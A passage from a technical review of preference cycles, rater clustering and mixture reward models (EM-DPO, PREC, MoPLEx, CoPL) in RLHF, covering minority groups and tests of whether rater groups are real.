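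Comparisons of how similar raters are can be non-transitive in one case. To allow for differences in difficulty, an analyst might compare Ana's agreement with two other raters only on response pairs that all three have labelled, so each comparison uses different data. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla label one pair, and only Ben agrees with Ana. Ana, Carla and Dan label another, and only Carla agrees with her. Ana, Dan and Ben label a third, and only Dan agrees with her. By this method, Ana is more like Ben than Carla, more like Carla than Dan, and more like Dan than Ben. Yet over all the pairs she shares with each of them, her agreement rate is the same, one out of two.

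People who judge similarity directly can produce cycles more easily. Someone comparing a lemon tart, a lemon chicken and a chicken pie might say that the tart is more like the pie than like the lemon chicken, because both have pastry, that the lemon chicken is more like the tart than like the pie, because both contain lemon, and that the pie is more like the lemon chicken than like the tart, because both contain chicken. The tart and the pie are then more similar than the tart and the lemon chicken, which are more similar than the lemon chicken and the pie, which are more similar than the tart and the pie.

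Single and complete linkage both first merge the most similar pair, which they find by elimination. If the algorithm starts by comparing tart–pie with tart–lemon chicken, tart–pie wins but then loses to lemon chicken–pie, so the two chicken dishes merge. If it starts with the other two pairs, tart–pie is compared last and wins, so the tart and the pie merge. Whichever of these three pairs is left until last wins, so the tree depends on the order of the questions.

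Methods that add up comparisons don't depend on the order. Each pair of dishes wins once and loses once, so all three AddS scores are zero and the result is a tie. In a larger dataset, the wins and losses within the cycle cancel, and comparisons with other dishes decide the merge. AddS-4 in effect computes net wins for pairs of objects, so it ignores the cyclic part of the similarity comparisons, just as net-win vectors ignore the cyclic part of a rater's labels. That is usually an advantage here, because clustering depends on which pairs are more similar overall. However, the guarantee of Perrot and colleagues covers only cycles that come from independent mistakes, so it doesn't cover those from a person who systematically switches between pastry, chicken and lemon.

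### Majority cycles from consistent raters

The majority preferences of a pool of raters can form a cycle even when no individual rater's preferences do. The Marquis de Condorcet described this voting paradox in 1785, and *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) applies it to rater types. One type ranks A over B over C, another ranks B over C over A, and a third ranks C over A over B. Two of the three types prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If every type makes up less than half of the pool, a majority of raters holds each of these preferences. With three equal types, each majority is two thirds.

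No reward model can give the majority's choice the higher score on all three pairs. Pásztor and colleagues point out that the fitted scores therefore depend on which pairs developers happened to collect. If the types are equally common, the model scores A highest when no labels compare A with C, B highest when none compare A with B, and C highest when none compare B with C.

The three types are easy to cluster, unlike the groups with opposite cycles. Raters of the same type agree on all three pairs, while raters of different types agree on only one. Each type also has its own net-win vector.

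Two groups can be enough to produce a cycle if one is less decisive than the other. Suppose 40% of raters always rank A over B over C. The other 60% lean the opposite way and follow a Bradley–Terry model with evenly spaced scores. If they choose B over A and C over B 80% of the time, they choose C over A 94% of the time. In the pooled labels, A is then preferred to B 52% of the time, B to C 52% of the time, and C to A 56% of the time.

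### Why a majority cycle is not proof of groups

A majority cycle can also appear by chance. If three raters each rank three responses at random, the probability of a majority cycle is 1 in 18. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) show in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that when three or more raters draw their rankings from the same distribution, which can favor some responses over others, the probability of at least one cycle rapidly approaches one as the number of responses grows. These raters have no lasting groups, so a cycle somewhere in a long list of responses is very weak evidence that such groups exist. This matters less for prompts with three or four responses, where cycles are rarer and more labels per pair can rule out chance.

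Raters can also share a cycle. If everyone prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, so does the majority, and there is only one group. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom*, which appeared in 2025, uses an older test that can sometimes detect this without rater identifiers. The test asks whether the choice probabilities could come from a mixture of rankings. For three responses, the mixture requires

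P(a over b) + P(b over c) + P(c over a) ≤ 2

because any one ranking satisfies at most two of the three preferences. Condorcet's three equal types reach exactly 2. Independent slips can't push transitive raters above the limit, since a rater who slips with probability e contributes at most 2 − e. If each share is 75%, the total is 2.25, and at least some raters must really be choosing in a circle. A total below 2 leaves both explanations open, and two equal groups with opposite cycles give 1.5, the same as a pool of coin-flippers.

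A mixture of rankings can fit well even if the rankings don't belong to different people. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, fitted mixtures of Bradley–Terry models to repeated choices by seven language models and to human answers from the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a runaway car should sacrifice. The human answers split into three orderings. One, with 59% of the weight, favored children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favored doctors and executives over them, and the third had the remaining 15%. These weights are shares of comparisons, and the model has no term for the person who answered, so the 26% could come from about a quarter of the participants or from about a quarter of each participant's answers.

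The language models' answers to factual questions show that several orderings can also arise without differences in values. When asked which of two US cities had more people, DeepSeek-R1 14B behaved like a mixture of orderings. Denver, the 19th largest US city, ranked third in 41% of the mixture by weight and 41st in the largest component. Chawla and colleagues attribute such patterns to persistent confusion about particular items. They also say their method can't distinguish several orderings from errors that are correlated across comparisons, which human raters are likely to make too.

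The absence of a majority cycle is not evidence against groups. If raters always follow their group's ranking and one group makes up more than half of the pool, the majority preference matches that group's ranking and so has no cycle.

### What researchers have measured

A dataset with only one response pair per prompt can't show cycles, because a cycle takes at least three responses to the same prompt. A cycle in one rater's choices can only appear if that rater labelled all three pairs. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, add that some sets of three labels can't test for a cycle. If response b has beaten both a and c, no choice between a and c can complete one.

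The way developers collect labels also often rules out cycles. A rater who scores each response, as in PRISM, or ranks four responses at once has to give a consistent order. Developers may also clean cycles out of their data. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a 2025 paper on curating preference data, describes correcting or down-weighting labels that both create cycles and contradict a reward model trained on verified human labels. If the cycles came from opposed groups, this cleaning would remove part of the evidence for those groups.

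Most available measurements of human votes come from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors choose between the answers of two unnamed language models. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) started with 57,477 of these comparisons. It dropped ties, which were 31% of the total, kept pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, and used the largest connected set, which had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. One score per model described the votes almost as well as a separate probability for every pair, losing only 0.0034 bits per comparison.

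Sampling error accounts for part of that loss. With 43 independent cycles and 15,001 votes, it would produce an average loss of about 0.0021 bits even if scores described the votes perfectly. The remaining 0.0013 bits correspond to an error of about two percentage points in a win probability near one half, so the votes contain only a little cyclic structure. The estimated remainder was largest for coding prompts.

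*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) also found that Arena votes on a selection of models did not fit a total ordering, although GPT-4 beat all the others. Both analyses pool votes from many people on many prompts, and they compare models instead of individual responses. If one model is best at code, another at poetry and a third at translation, they could beat each other in a circle even if all the voters had the same tastes.

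There is little public evidence on how often an individual rater's choices between responses form cycles. Jahan and colleagues assembled 1.3 million human preference labels but report cycle rates only for language models acting as judges: 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

Labelling mistakes could explain cycle rates of this size. If a rater has a fixed ranking of three responses and mislabels each pair independently with probability e, the labels form a cycle with probability e(1 − e). This is 13% at an error rate of 0.15 and 21% at 0.3, and pure guessing gives 25%. Mistakes are also more likely between responses of similar quality. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) shows that when items have evenly spaced Bradley–Terry scores, noise produces cycles almost entirely among items with close scores. A cycle among three responses of obviously different quality would therefore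 be much harder to explain as noise.

Repeating the three questions in a second session would help separate real cycles from slips. At a slip rate of 0.15, a rater with a fixed ranking produces the same cycle in both sessions about 1% of the time, while a rater with cyclic preferences does so about 38% of the time. A developer could include a few sets of these repeated questions among the landmark pairs.

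### Models that allow cycles

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that can represent cycles. It uses the same split as Jiang and colleagues. The model gives each response a score and a vector, then adds a cyclic term computed from the vectors to the difference in scores. With a small Gemma model, this improved the result on a standard reward-model test by 1.23%.

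The data used to test cycles directly were constructed from existing ratings, so they don't show that people have cyclic preferences. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) had built similar data by changing the criterion from one comparison to the next, so that A might beat B on honesty and B might beat C on helpfulness. These tests show that a model can learn cycles when the data contain them.

Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, offer a more general statistical model. It drops the assumption that one hidden ranking governs all the probabilities and writes

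P(a beats b) = σ(M(a, b)), with M(b, a) = −M(a, b)

The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which M(a, b) is a difference between two scores. Without restrictions, M would have a separate value for every pair, and most pairs in a large dataset have few comparisons or none. Lee and Chen therefore limit the nuclear norm of M, the sum of its singular values, which favours tables made up of a few underlying patterns. They prove that the average squared error of the estimated probabilities shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(np), where n is the number of items and p is roughly the chance that two items are compared. No method can guarantee a better rate under the same assumptions, up to a constant factor.

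They tested the model on the strategy game StarCraft II and on professional tennis. For 1,958 StarCraft II players, it predicted 76.6% of held-out results, compared with 71.3% for Bradley–Terry. In 70% of sets of three players, the fitted probabilities conflicted with a single ranking. For example, one player might beat the stronger of two opponents more often than the weaker. For 723 tennis players, Bradley–Terry was slightly better, at 65.8% against 65.2%. Allowing cycles helps when there are enough of them to learn from, and the small cyclic part of the Arena votes looks more like the tennis data than the StarCraft data.

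The model has one table M for all raters and no term for who made each comparison, so it can't separate groups of raters. It could represent the majority cycle of Condorcet's three types, but it wouldn't show that there were three types or who belonged to which. With two equal groups whose cycles run in opposite directions, every pooled probability is one half, so every entry of M is zero. Lee and Chen suggest adding terms for differences between raters, such as their reliability, as future work. The model also relies on many items being compared with one another for its accuracy, and a prompt with four responses has only six pairs.

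## Fitting a separate preference model to each group

A single preference model can't show which raters disagree with one another, even if it allows cycles. The main alternative to comparison-based clustering therefore gives each group its own model. The analyst assumes there are K groups and places each rater in the group whose model best predicts that rater's labels. Because neither the groups nor the models are known in advance, the analyst starts by guessing one, uses it to estimate the other, and then keeps re-estimating each from the other.

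*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the choice of how many models to fit as a trade-off between bias and variance. A single model for all raters is biased because it mixes different preferences. A separate model for each rater avoids this bias but is noisier because it trains on fewer labels. Fitting one model per group is a compromise between the two.

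### How EM-DPO works

Chidambaram and colleagues built their algorithm, EM-DPO, from two existing methods. Expectation–maximisation (EM) is a standard way to fit models with hidden groups. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference labels without first training a reward model. After DPO, the reward of a response is implicit in how much more likely the trained model is to write it:

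r_k(x, y) = c · log( π_k(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π₀ the starting language model and π_k the copy trained for group k. The constant c controls how strongly training penalises drift from the starting model. The chance that a member of group k picks y from the responses on offer is

P_k(y) = exp(r_k(x, y)) / Σ exp(r_k(x, y′))

where the sum runs over all the responses on offer. With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

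Each round of the algorithm has two steps:

1. The E-step computes the probability γ_ik that rater i belongs to group k. If η_k is the current estimate of the group's share of raters, then γ_ik = η_k Π_j P_k(label j) / Σ_l η_l Π_j P_l(label j), where the products run over all of rater i's labels.
2. The M-step sets η_k to the average of γ_ik over all raters. It then retrains every group's model on everyone's labels, giving rater i's labels the weight γ_ik in model k. In symbols, model k maximises Σ_i γ_ik Σ_j log P_k(label j of rater i).

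Suppose two equal groups hold opposite preferences on some response pairs, and each group's model gives its own group's choice a probability of 80%. If a rater agrees with the first group on four of these pairs and with the second on one, the odds that the rater belongs to the first group are 64 to 1, a probability of 98%. With only one label, agreeing with the first group, the probability would be 80%. If the first group made up only a fifth of the raters, these probabilities would fall to 94% and 50%.

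Uncontested pairs hardly affect the result, because both models assign about the same probability to each choice and the factors cancel. This is an important advantage over agreement rates, where uncontested pairs add noise. Once the models are accurate, a rater with 20 labels, only four of them on contested pairs, ends up in the right group about 90% of the time. Comparing agreement rates gave the right answer only about 69% of the time when one in five of 20 shared pairs was contested. The difference is large, although the two tasks are not identical and accurate models are hard to get.

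The K models also need to start out different from one another. If they start out identical, every rater belongs equally to every group, so all the models receive the same training and never separate. Chidambaram and colleagues start from a rough grouping produced by k-means. They warn that EM is sensitive to this starting point and can stall before it reaches the best solution.

### What EM-DPO recovered in tests

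In their hardest test, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated people with three personalities. They used a dataset of 990 phrases, such as "act wild and crazy", each scored on one of five personality traits. Each simulated person weighted the traits and chose the phrase that fitted best, with Bradley–Terry noise. Two of the personalities had exactly opposite weights and each made up 30% of the population, while the third made up the other 40%. Each person gave only one label, so by the identifiability results, the groups could be identified from choices among three phrases but not from choices between two.

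The table shows how often the best model for each personality predicted its choices.

| Training | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, two phrases | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three phrases | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| K-means on chosen text, three phrases | 56.0% | 56.2% | 59.1% |
| True personalities known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

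Three-way choices helped the two opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but the third did better with the pooled model. Weighted by group size, EM-DPO's accuracy was 60.4% with three phrases per choice and 58.0% with two, and the pooled model's was also 58.0%. Training on the true personalities gave 74.4%, but also used more data. Some of the gain from three phrases may come from the extra information in each choice, since the k-means method also improved by about one point.

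These figures also slightly overstate the method's performance, because for each personality the researchers picked the model in the set that fit it best on the test data. They did not measure how many people the algorithm assigned correctly, and with only one label per person it could not have assigned many with confidence.

A second test also simulated people, but used real survey percentages from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. For each of 1,500 simulated people, the researchers drew answers to 32 questions at random from that person's country's answers and recorded another random option as rejected. Accuracy weighted by population was 74.2% for EM-DPO, 73.9% for the pooled model and 74.8% for models trained on the true countries. Knowing the countries added less than one point over the pooled model, so there was little to gain from finding the groups.

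EM-DPO did widen the reward margin, the average gap in implied reward between the chosen and rejected answers. For Pakistan, the margin rose from 1.19 to 1.62, compared with 1.18 for the model trained on true labels. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that EM-DPO may have found structure within the countries. But accuracy barely changed, so the model may just have become more confident in much the same predictions.

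They also used the margin to choose the number of groups. For both datasets, the margin either peaked at four groups or rose only slightly beyond that, so they chose four, even though the personality data contained three. The number of groups that improves a model's scores is therefore weak evidence of how many kinds of rater there are.

### Placing each rater in exactly one group

Some methods use hard assignment, which puts each rater entirely in the most likely group. Park and colleagues (2024) do this, as do Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) in *MaxMin-RLHF*. Park and colleagues first learn a set of text features from all raters' labels and write each rater's reward as a weighted sum of those features, so the labels from a single rater or group only have to determine the weights. They then assign each rater to the cluster whose reward model makes that rater's labels most likely.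 They give guarantees on how much data this needs, assuming that raters' weights vary enough to cover every feature.

Hard assignment can make groups look more distinct than they are. In an extreme case, all raters label the same single response pair by tossing a coin. The method can put everyone who chose A in one group and everyone who chose B in the other, so each group seems perfectly consistent. More labels per rater reduce this effect, but a rater's mistakes still tend to make assignment to the group they match more likely.

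Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, use a compromise they call leaky EM. Their method, PREC, assigns each user to one group but gives the user's labels a weight of 0.05, instead of zero, in the other groups. This stops a group that temporarily has very few members from fitting the noise in their labels. They prove that each round improves a single objective or leaves it unchanged, so the objective converges. The proof doesn't show that the resulting groups are the true ones.

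The leak matters most for small groups. If a group contains 5% of users and everyone gives the same number of labels, the other 95% supply almost half the total weight in training its model. This makes the model more stable but also pulls it towards the majority's preferences.

Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking robots. Thirty scripted users each rated a different set of 50 short movements as good or bad, according to their own weights on three qualities such as posture and energy use. PREC compared users through an encoder, a network it had trained without labels to predict how a robot's state changes after each action.

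The researchers measured the clusters with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when users are closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. With two clusters, PREC scored 0.64 and the best alternative scored 0.62. With five, the scores were 0.54 and 0.27. That alternative fitted a model to each user separately and then clustered the models, so errors from fitting to sparse labels carried over into the clusters. It did worse even though it had access to the three qualities that determined the users' ratings.

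On one of the robots, the researchers varied the number of labels each user gave. Group models clearly outperformed both a single pooled model and individual models at 10 to 50 labels per user, but individual models gave the highest average satisfaction at 500. Group models are therefore most useful when raters have given too few labels to fit individual ones. In PREC, the developer chooses the number of groups, K, based on how many robot policies they can check and maintain, so K isn't meant to show how many kinds of users there are.

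### Grouping rankings instead of raters

*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups individual rankings without needing to know who gave them. It uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to longer rankings. In this model, the rater picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on, and each choice follows the same formula as P_k above.

Short rankings can hide the groups. Suppose half the raters rank four responses in the order A, B, C, D and the other half in the order B, A, D, C. If each person ranks only three of the four, the results are the same as for a population split evenly between A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. Both populations are evenly divided on A versus B and on C versus D, but you can't tell from these rankings whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D. Linking several rankings from the same rater would settle this.

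Li and colleagues prove that a mixture of k groups is not always identifiable from rankings of fewer than 2k responses, so four groups would need rankings of at least eight. The proof uses special groups in which all responses but one have equal scores, so it doesn't show that typical groups are unrecoverable. In their simulations, however, pairwise comparisons of this kind gave nearly random assignments for three or four groups, even with 100,000 of them.

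Their remedy is to generate extra responses with the starting language model and rank them all below the responses that people ranked. No rater judged these extra responses, so ranking them last is an assumption rather than evidence about preferences. When the researchers scored the generated responses with separately trained models, 81% did fall below the existing ones. Their second identifiability theorem also doesn't quite fit the procedure, because it considers every ranking in which any of the responses might come first, while the training data always rank the generated ones last.

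On rankings by four criteria (helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following), the method still identified the criterion behind 70.9% of rankings, when random guessing would give 25%. EM-DPO and two other mixture methods reached about 27%. With 12 demographic profiles, the new method reached 57.1% and the others 18% to 20%. EM-DPO was designed to combine many labels from one rater, which it couldn't do here because the tests treated each ranking as a separate case. The four criteria also don't correspond to four groups of people, since one person can care about all of them.

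The generated responses account for only part of the improvement. The full method correctly predicted which response ranked higher 75.0% of the time, compared with 70.7% without the generated responses and 65.5% with a single model in place of the mixture.

### Raters without discrete groups

Real raters may differ by degree, and some methods don't sort them into groups. PAL, for example, fits an ideal point for each rater, which requires rater identifiers and a coordinate space. An analyst can then look for groups among the ideal points, although the distances between points can be misleading.

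*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) starts from a network that links each rater positively to the responses they chose and negatively to those they rejected. Each rater and response begins with a random list of numbers. The method repeatedly updates each list using the lists of its neighbours, and is trained so that the lists predict the preference labels. Information can therefore pass from one rater to another through a chain of people and responses, before any model has read the text.

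This helps a great deal when labels are sparse. In one of their tests, 10,000 simulated raters each labelled eight pairs out of 25,993. Two raters shared about 0.0025 pairs on average, so nearly all agreement rates were undefined. But each rater shared at least one pair with about 25 others, each of whom shared pairs with about 25 more, so a few steps connected almost everyone.

A single chain is weak evidence, so the method has to combine many of them. If raters follow their group's preference 80% of the time and every shared pair is contested, one shared pair correctly indicates whether two raters are in the same group 68% of the time. A chain through one intermediary does so only 56% of the time.

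Choi and colleagues then use each rater's numbers to adjust a reward model that reads the responses. For a new rater, they average the numbers of existing raters, giving more weight to those whose predicted preferences match the new rater's labels. They report that CoPL consistently predicted preferences better than PAL and other personalised models, for both existing and new raters. The simulated raters came from two or four groups with different priorities, such as helpfulness and honesty, so the test doesn't show how CoPL handles people whose priorities differ only by degree.

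Pairwise calibrated rewards don't use rater identifiers. The aim is a weighted set of reward models that matches how raters split on every response pair. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, models with 60% of the total weight should score A higher. This preserves disagreement that a single score would average away. A developer can use anonymous labels if there are enough of them to estimate the shares.

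But the individual models need not correspond to groups of people. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the direct answer to each of two prompts. In a set of five equally weighted models, the same three could prefer the direct answer both times. Or one model could prefer it both times, two others only on the first prompt, and the remaining two only on the second. Both sets are perfectly calibrated, and the shares alone don't show which is closer to the real population, just as the short rankings didn't show who preferred what.

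### Relating raters who share no response pairs

Ana has labelled answers about cooking, and Ben has labelled answers about tax. If both usually choose the shorter response, a model that reads the text can detect the resemblance. Their agreement rate can't be calculated, because they have no response pairs in common. Methods based only on comparisons may still connect them through other raters, but not if Ana and Ben are on teams that labelled entirely separate batches. The main advantage of text-reading models is that they can compare raters even in that case.

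But their results depend on how they represent the text. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. They represented each rater by the average embedding of the responses the rater chose and a measure of length, then clustered the raters with k-means. The adjusted Rand index was 0.443, well above chance but far from full recovery of the groups. They attribute the blurred boundaries to the embedding mainly capturing meaning, while the groups differed more in style.

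The average of the chosen text also depends on the prompts, not just the rater's taste, so if raters write their own prompts, the clusters may reflect topics. EM-DPO largely avoids this because it compares only responses to the same prompt, but it still relies on the model to generalize a preference from one topic to another. For example, if Ana likes short recipes but long tax advice, EM-DPO may put her in the wrong group if it has only her cooking labels.

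The table compares the main methods tested on planted groups or simulated users.

| Source | Rater information needed | What the method represents | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chidambaram and colleagues | Identifier; more labels per rater help | Text | Simulated people, some based on survey percentages |
| Kim and colleagues | Identifier and a few dozen labels | Robot movements | 30 scripted users |
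| Li and colleagues | None | Text | Four criteria and 12 profiles |
| Choi and colleagues | Identifier and 8 or 16 labels | Raters and responses, then text | 10,000 simulated raters |
| Gopinadh and colleagues | Identifier and 15 to 18 prompts | Average of chosen text | 60 simulated raters |

None of these tests included linkage built only from comparisons, so they don't show which approach finds groups better when raters share response pairs. The tests also used planted groups or preferences, based on features that the models could often learn from the text. Real raters may disagree about something the representation leaves out. Agreement rates would still reflect that disagreement if the raters had labelled pairs that brought it out.

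The approaches also differ in when the analyst chooses K, the number of groups. A mixture model needs K before training and must be retrained to change it, while a linkage tree can be cut at several levels after it is built. The analyst still has to decide where to cut the tree, and clustering the comparisons alone doesn't produce a reward model that can score new text.

A developer could start EM-DPO from groups found by comparing raters on a common set of landmark pairs, instead of from k-means on text. Alternatively, the developer could keep the landmark labels out of training and use them to check the groups. If a text-reading model has found real groups, raters in the same group should agree more often on the landmark pairs than raters in different groups.

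### What happens to smaller groups

Chakraborty and colleagues proved that a pooled reward model must fit a distinctive group badly if the group is small. They measure the distance between the pooled model's parameters and those of the best model for the group, and show that it is at least

ε(1 − η) / (4D)

where η is the group's share of the population, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and D is a limit on the size of the text features. For equally distinctive groups, the minimum distance is nine times as large for a 10% group as for a 90% one. They illustrated the problem with film reviews, for which they constructed a majority that wanted positive text and a minority that wanted concise text. A language model trained on the pooled preferences wrote very positive reviews but ignored conciseness.

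Separate models can help, but the evidence is mixed. In the survey test of EM-DPO, accuracy rose from 68.1% to 71.0% for Britain, the smallest group, but fell from 73.2% to 71.5% for Indonesia, the next smallest. Gopinadh and colleagues report much larger gains. With three reward models instead of one, overall accuracy rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 15.9 percentage points to 9.6.

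However, that experiment provides little evidence about minorities. The paper calls two of its groups minorities, but each of the three had 20 raters. The pooled model also did worse than random guessing, so it was easy to beat. The test set held a quarter of the raters, with about 80 comparisons per group, so even the remaining gap of 9.6 points could easily be due to chance.

Assigning raters to the wrong group does far more harm to a small group's model than to a large one's. Suppose an analyst divides 900 majority and 100 minority raters using five contested landmark pairs, then trains each group's model on the raters' other labels. Raters follow their group's preference 80% of the time, and the analyst already knows what each group prefers. If the analyst assigns each rater to the group whose preferences they matched more often, about 6% of raters are misassigned. The minority's cluster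 then contains 94 of its own members and 52 from the majority. On a new contested pair, only 59% of the labels in that cluster favour the minority's choice, instead of 80%. The majority's cluster is almost unaffected. Wu and colleagues assumed groups of equal size when they found that a few misassigned raters do little harm.

Taking the group sizes into account, as the η_k term in EM-DPO does, means the minority's model is trained on far fewer labels from majority raters. Its cluster now contains 74 minority raters and six majority raters, and about 76% of the cluster's labels on contested pairs favour the minority's choice. But the other 26 minority raters are in the majority's cluster, so if a developer gave each rater their own cluster's model, about a quarter of the minority would get the wrong one. More landmark pairs would put fewer raters from either group in the wrong cluster.

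Developers who can deploy only one chatbot have to combine the groups' models. Chakraborty and colleagues train the chatbot to maximise the lowest reward among the groups. But preference labels don't determine the absolute level of reward, so adding a constant to all of one group's scores would fit the labels equally well and could change which group appears worst off.

Chidambaram and colleagues instead minimise the largest regret across groups, where a group's regret is the reward it loses by using the shared model instead of its own. Because regret is a difference between two rewards, adding a constant to a group's scores doesn't change it. On the survey data, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary pooled training. On the personality data, it was 3.44, compared with 4.14.

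Regret still depends on how consistently a group chooses. The Bradley–Terry model gives smaller score differences to raters who often make mistakes, so their losses look smaller even if they care just as much about the outcome. The calculation also protects only the groups that the clustering found. If the algorithm has merged a real minority into a larger group, that minority's regret is not calculated separately.

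## Whether real raters form distinct groups

Giving each group its own reward model helps minorities only if the groups are real, and clustering alone can't show that they are. Linkage, k-means and mixture models return groups from any labels, even if every rater chose at random. An analyst therefore needs a definition of a group that a population can fail to meet, and tests for whether the population meets it.

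### A definition

A rater's lean on a response pair runs from −1 (always choosing the second response) to +1 (always choosing the first), and the rater's leans on a common set of response pairs make up their profile. Raters form distinct groups if these four conditions hold:

- The profiles bunch around two or more centres, with few raters in between. If we place every rater on the line joining two centres, raters must be scarcer somewhere between the centres than they are near either one.
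- Any two centres lean in opposite directions on some response pairs, so that there are contested pairs.
- The same raters stay together on new response pairs of the same kind, and on another day.
- The division remains after we remove choices that follow a rule with no regard to meaning, such as "pick the longer one".

The definition depends on the set of response pairs. Raters could form groups on questions about abortion and none on recipes.

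### Four patterns that look like groups

The hardest pattern to rule out is a continuum that the algorithm has cut in two. Suppose each rater has a single lean towards shorter responses, and the leans are spread evenly from −1 to +1. Two raters with leans a and b agree with probability (1 + ab)/2. If we cut the population at zero, the halves have average leans of −0.5 and +0.5, so two raters agree on average 62.5% of the time within a half and 37.5% of the time across halves. We would get the same percentages from two distinct groups in which every rater has a lean of exactly −0.5 or exactly +0.5.

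The two populations differ in how many raters fall in the middle. If everyone labels 40 of these pairs, 17% of raters in the evenly spread population choose the shorter response between 17 and 23 times, compared with about 1% in the population with two camps.

Clustering can also separate raters by how careful they are, because careful raters agree with one another more than careless ones do. To check for this, the analyst can compare the response that most members of each cluster chose on each pair. If these majority choices match on nearly every pair, the clusters differ in reliability rather than preference.

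A shared habit, such as always picking the longer response, is harder to tell apart from a real preference. Landmark pairs can help if the longer response adds only padding, which a rater who likes detail should reject. Randomising the order of responses for each rater also reveals a habit of picking the first one.

Finally, raters may have seen different prompts. If two teams labelled separate batches, a measure such as k₁ will group raters by team even if everyone has the same tastes. Raj also notes that raters use the rating scale differently and that pooled models treat this as a difference in preference. Clustering on raw scores can separate generous raters from strict ones, so it is safer to cluster only on which response each rater scored higher.

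### Shuffling labels among raters

The first test compares the real clusters with clusters from labels that have lost their connection to particular people.

1. Choose a measure of strength, such as the average agreement rate within clusters minus the average between them.
2. Cluster the raters and record the measure.
3. For each response pair, keep the labels but deal them out at random among the raters who labelled it. If three raters chose A and one chose B, the pair still has three labels for A and one for B.
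4. Repeat the whole clustering on the shuffled labels, including the choice of the number of groups.
5. Do this 999 times. The p-value is one plus the number of shuffles that match or beat the real result, divided by 1,000.

Repeating the clustering matters because the algorithm searches for a strong split and will find one even in noise. If 200 raters judge 20 response pairs by coin toss, splitting them by their answers to just one pair produces two groups whose members agree with each other about five percentage points more often than with members of the other group.

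In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) used this kind of shuffle on two tasks in which four raters explained their judgments of sentence pairs. They reassigned each item's explanations among the raters 5,000 times, and the real differences in writing style were much larger than those after shuffling. It was hard to tell who wrote a single explanation, though. On one of the tasks, a classifier identified the right rater 57% of the time from one explanation and 96% of the time from the average of 50.

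That study shows that individuals differ, and a small p-value from clustering raters shows only the same thing. Raters who vary along a continuum, or a mixture of careful and careless raters, would also produce stronger clusters than the shuffled data. The test can detect when clusters arise only because teams rated separate batches. Shuffling within response pairs leaves each team's batch intact, so the shuffled clusters are just as strong. But the test needs several raters per pair. In PRISM, each response pair has one rater, so every shuffle returns the original data.

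### Checking the groups on other response pairs

The second test clusters raters on some of the data and checks the clusters on the rest.

1. Divide the prompts at random into two halves, keeping all the response pairs from one prompt together.
2. Cluster the raters using only the first half.
3. On the second half, subtract the average agreement rate of raters in different clusters from that of raters in the same cluster.
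4. Swap the halves, then repeat with other random divisions.

If raters chose by coin toss, the expected gap on the second half would be zero. A small gap doesn't necessarily mean that the real groups are close together, since the clustering may have sorted the raters badly. With two equal groups, misplacing a share f of each multiplies the gap by (1 − 2f)². If 10% of each group is misplaced, a true gap of 14.7 points shrinks to 9.4.

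The analyst can also choose the halves deliberately. Clustering on cooking prompts and checking on political ones shows whether a division extends beyond one topic. Using two sessions on different days shows whether it lasts.

### Repeating the clustering on other raters

If the groups are real, leaving out some raters should barely change where the others go. The adjusted Rand index measures this. For two clusterings of the same raters, let N be the number of couples of raters, A the number that share a cluster in the first clustering, B the number that do so in the second, and T the number that do so in both. Then

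adjusted Rand index = (T − AB/N) / ((A + B)/2 − AB/N)

where AB/N is the value of T that chance would give on average. In the six-rater example, the true groups had three members each, and single linkage moved C to the wrong one. That gives N = 15, A = 6, B = 7 and T = 4, so the index is 0.32, even though only one rater has moved.

1. Draw 80% of the raters at random, without picking anyone twice. A duplicated rater would agree perfectly with their own copy and create a false cluster.
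2. Cluster this sample, then repeat with 100 or more other samples.
3. For every two samples, compute the index on the raters who appear in both.

A high average index is necessary but not sufficient to show that raters form distinct groups, because splitting a continuum in two can also give stable halves. If 5% of each half switch sides from one sample to the next, the index is still about 0.81. It helps to check which raters switch, because on a continuum many raters sit near the cut and move back and forth across it.

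### Comparing groups with a continuous model

Only a direct comparison can separate groups from a continuum.

1. Hold out a fifth of each rater's labels.
2. On the rest, fit a pooled model, models with two or more groups, and a continuous model that gives each rater a position on one or two scales. Let raters differ in reliability in all of them.
3. Score each model by the average log-probability it gives to the held-out labels.
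4. Use the fitted continuous model to generate artificial labels for the same raters and response pairs, then cluster those labels. Repeat this many times.

If the real clusters are no stronger or more stable than the artificial ones, there is no evidence of groups beyond a continuum.

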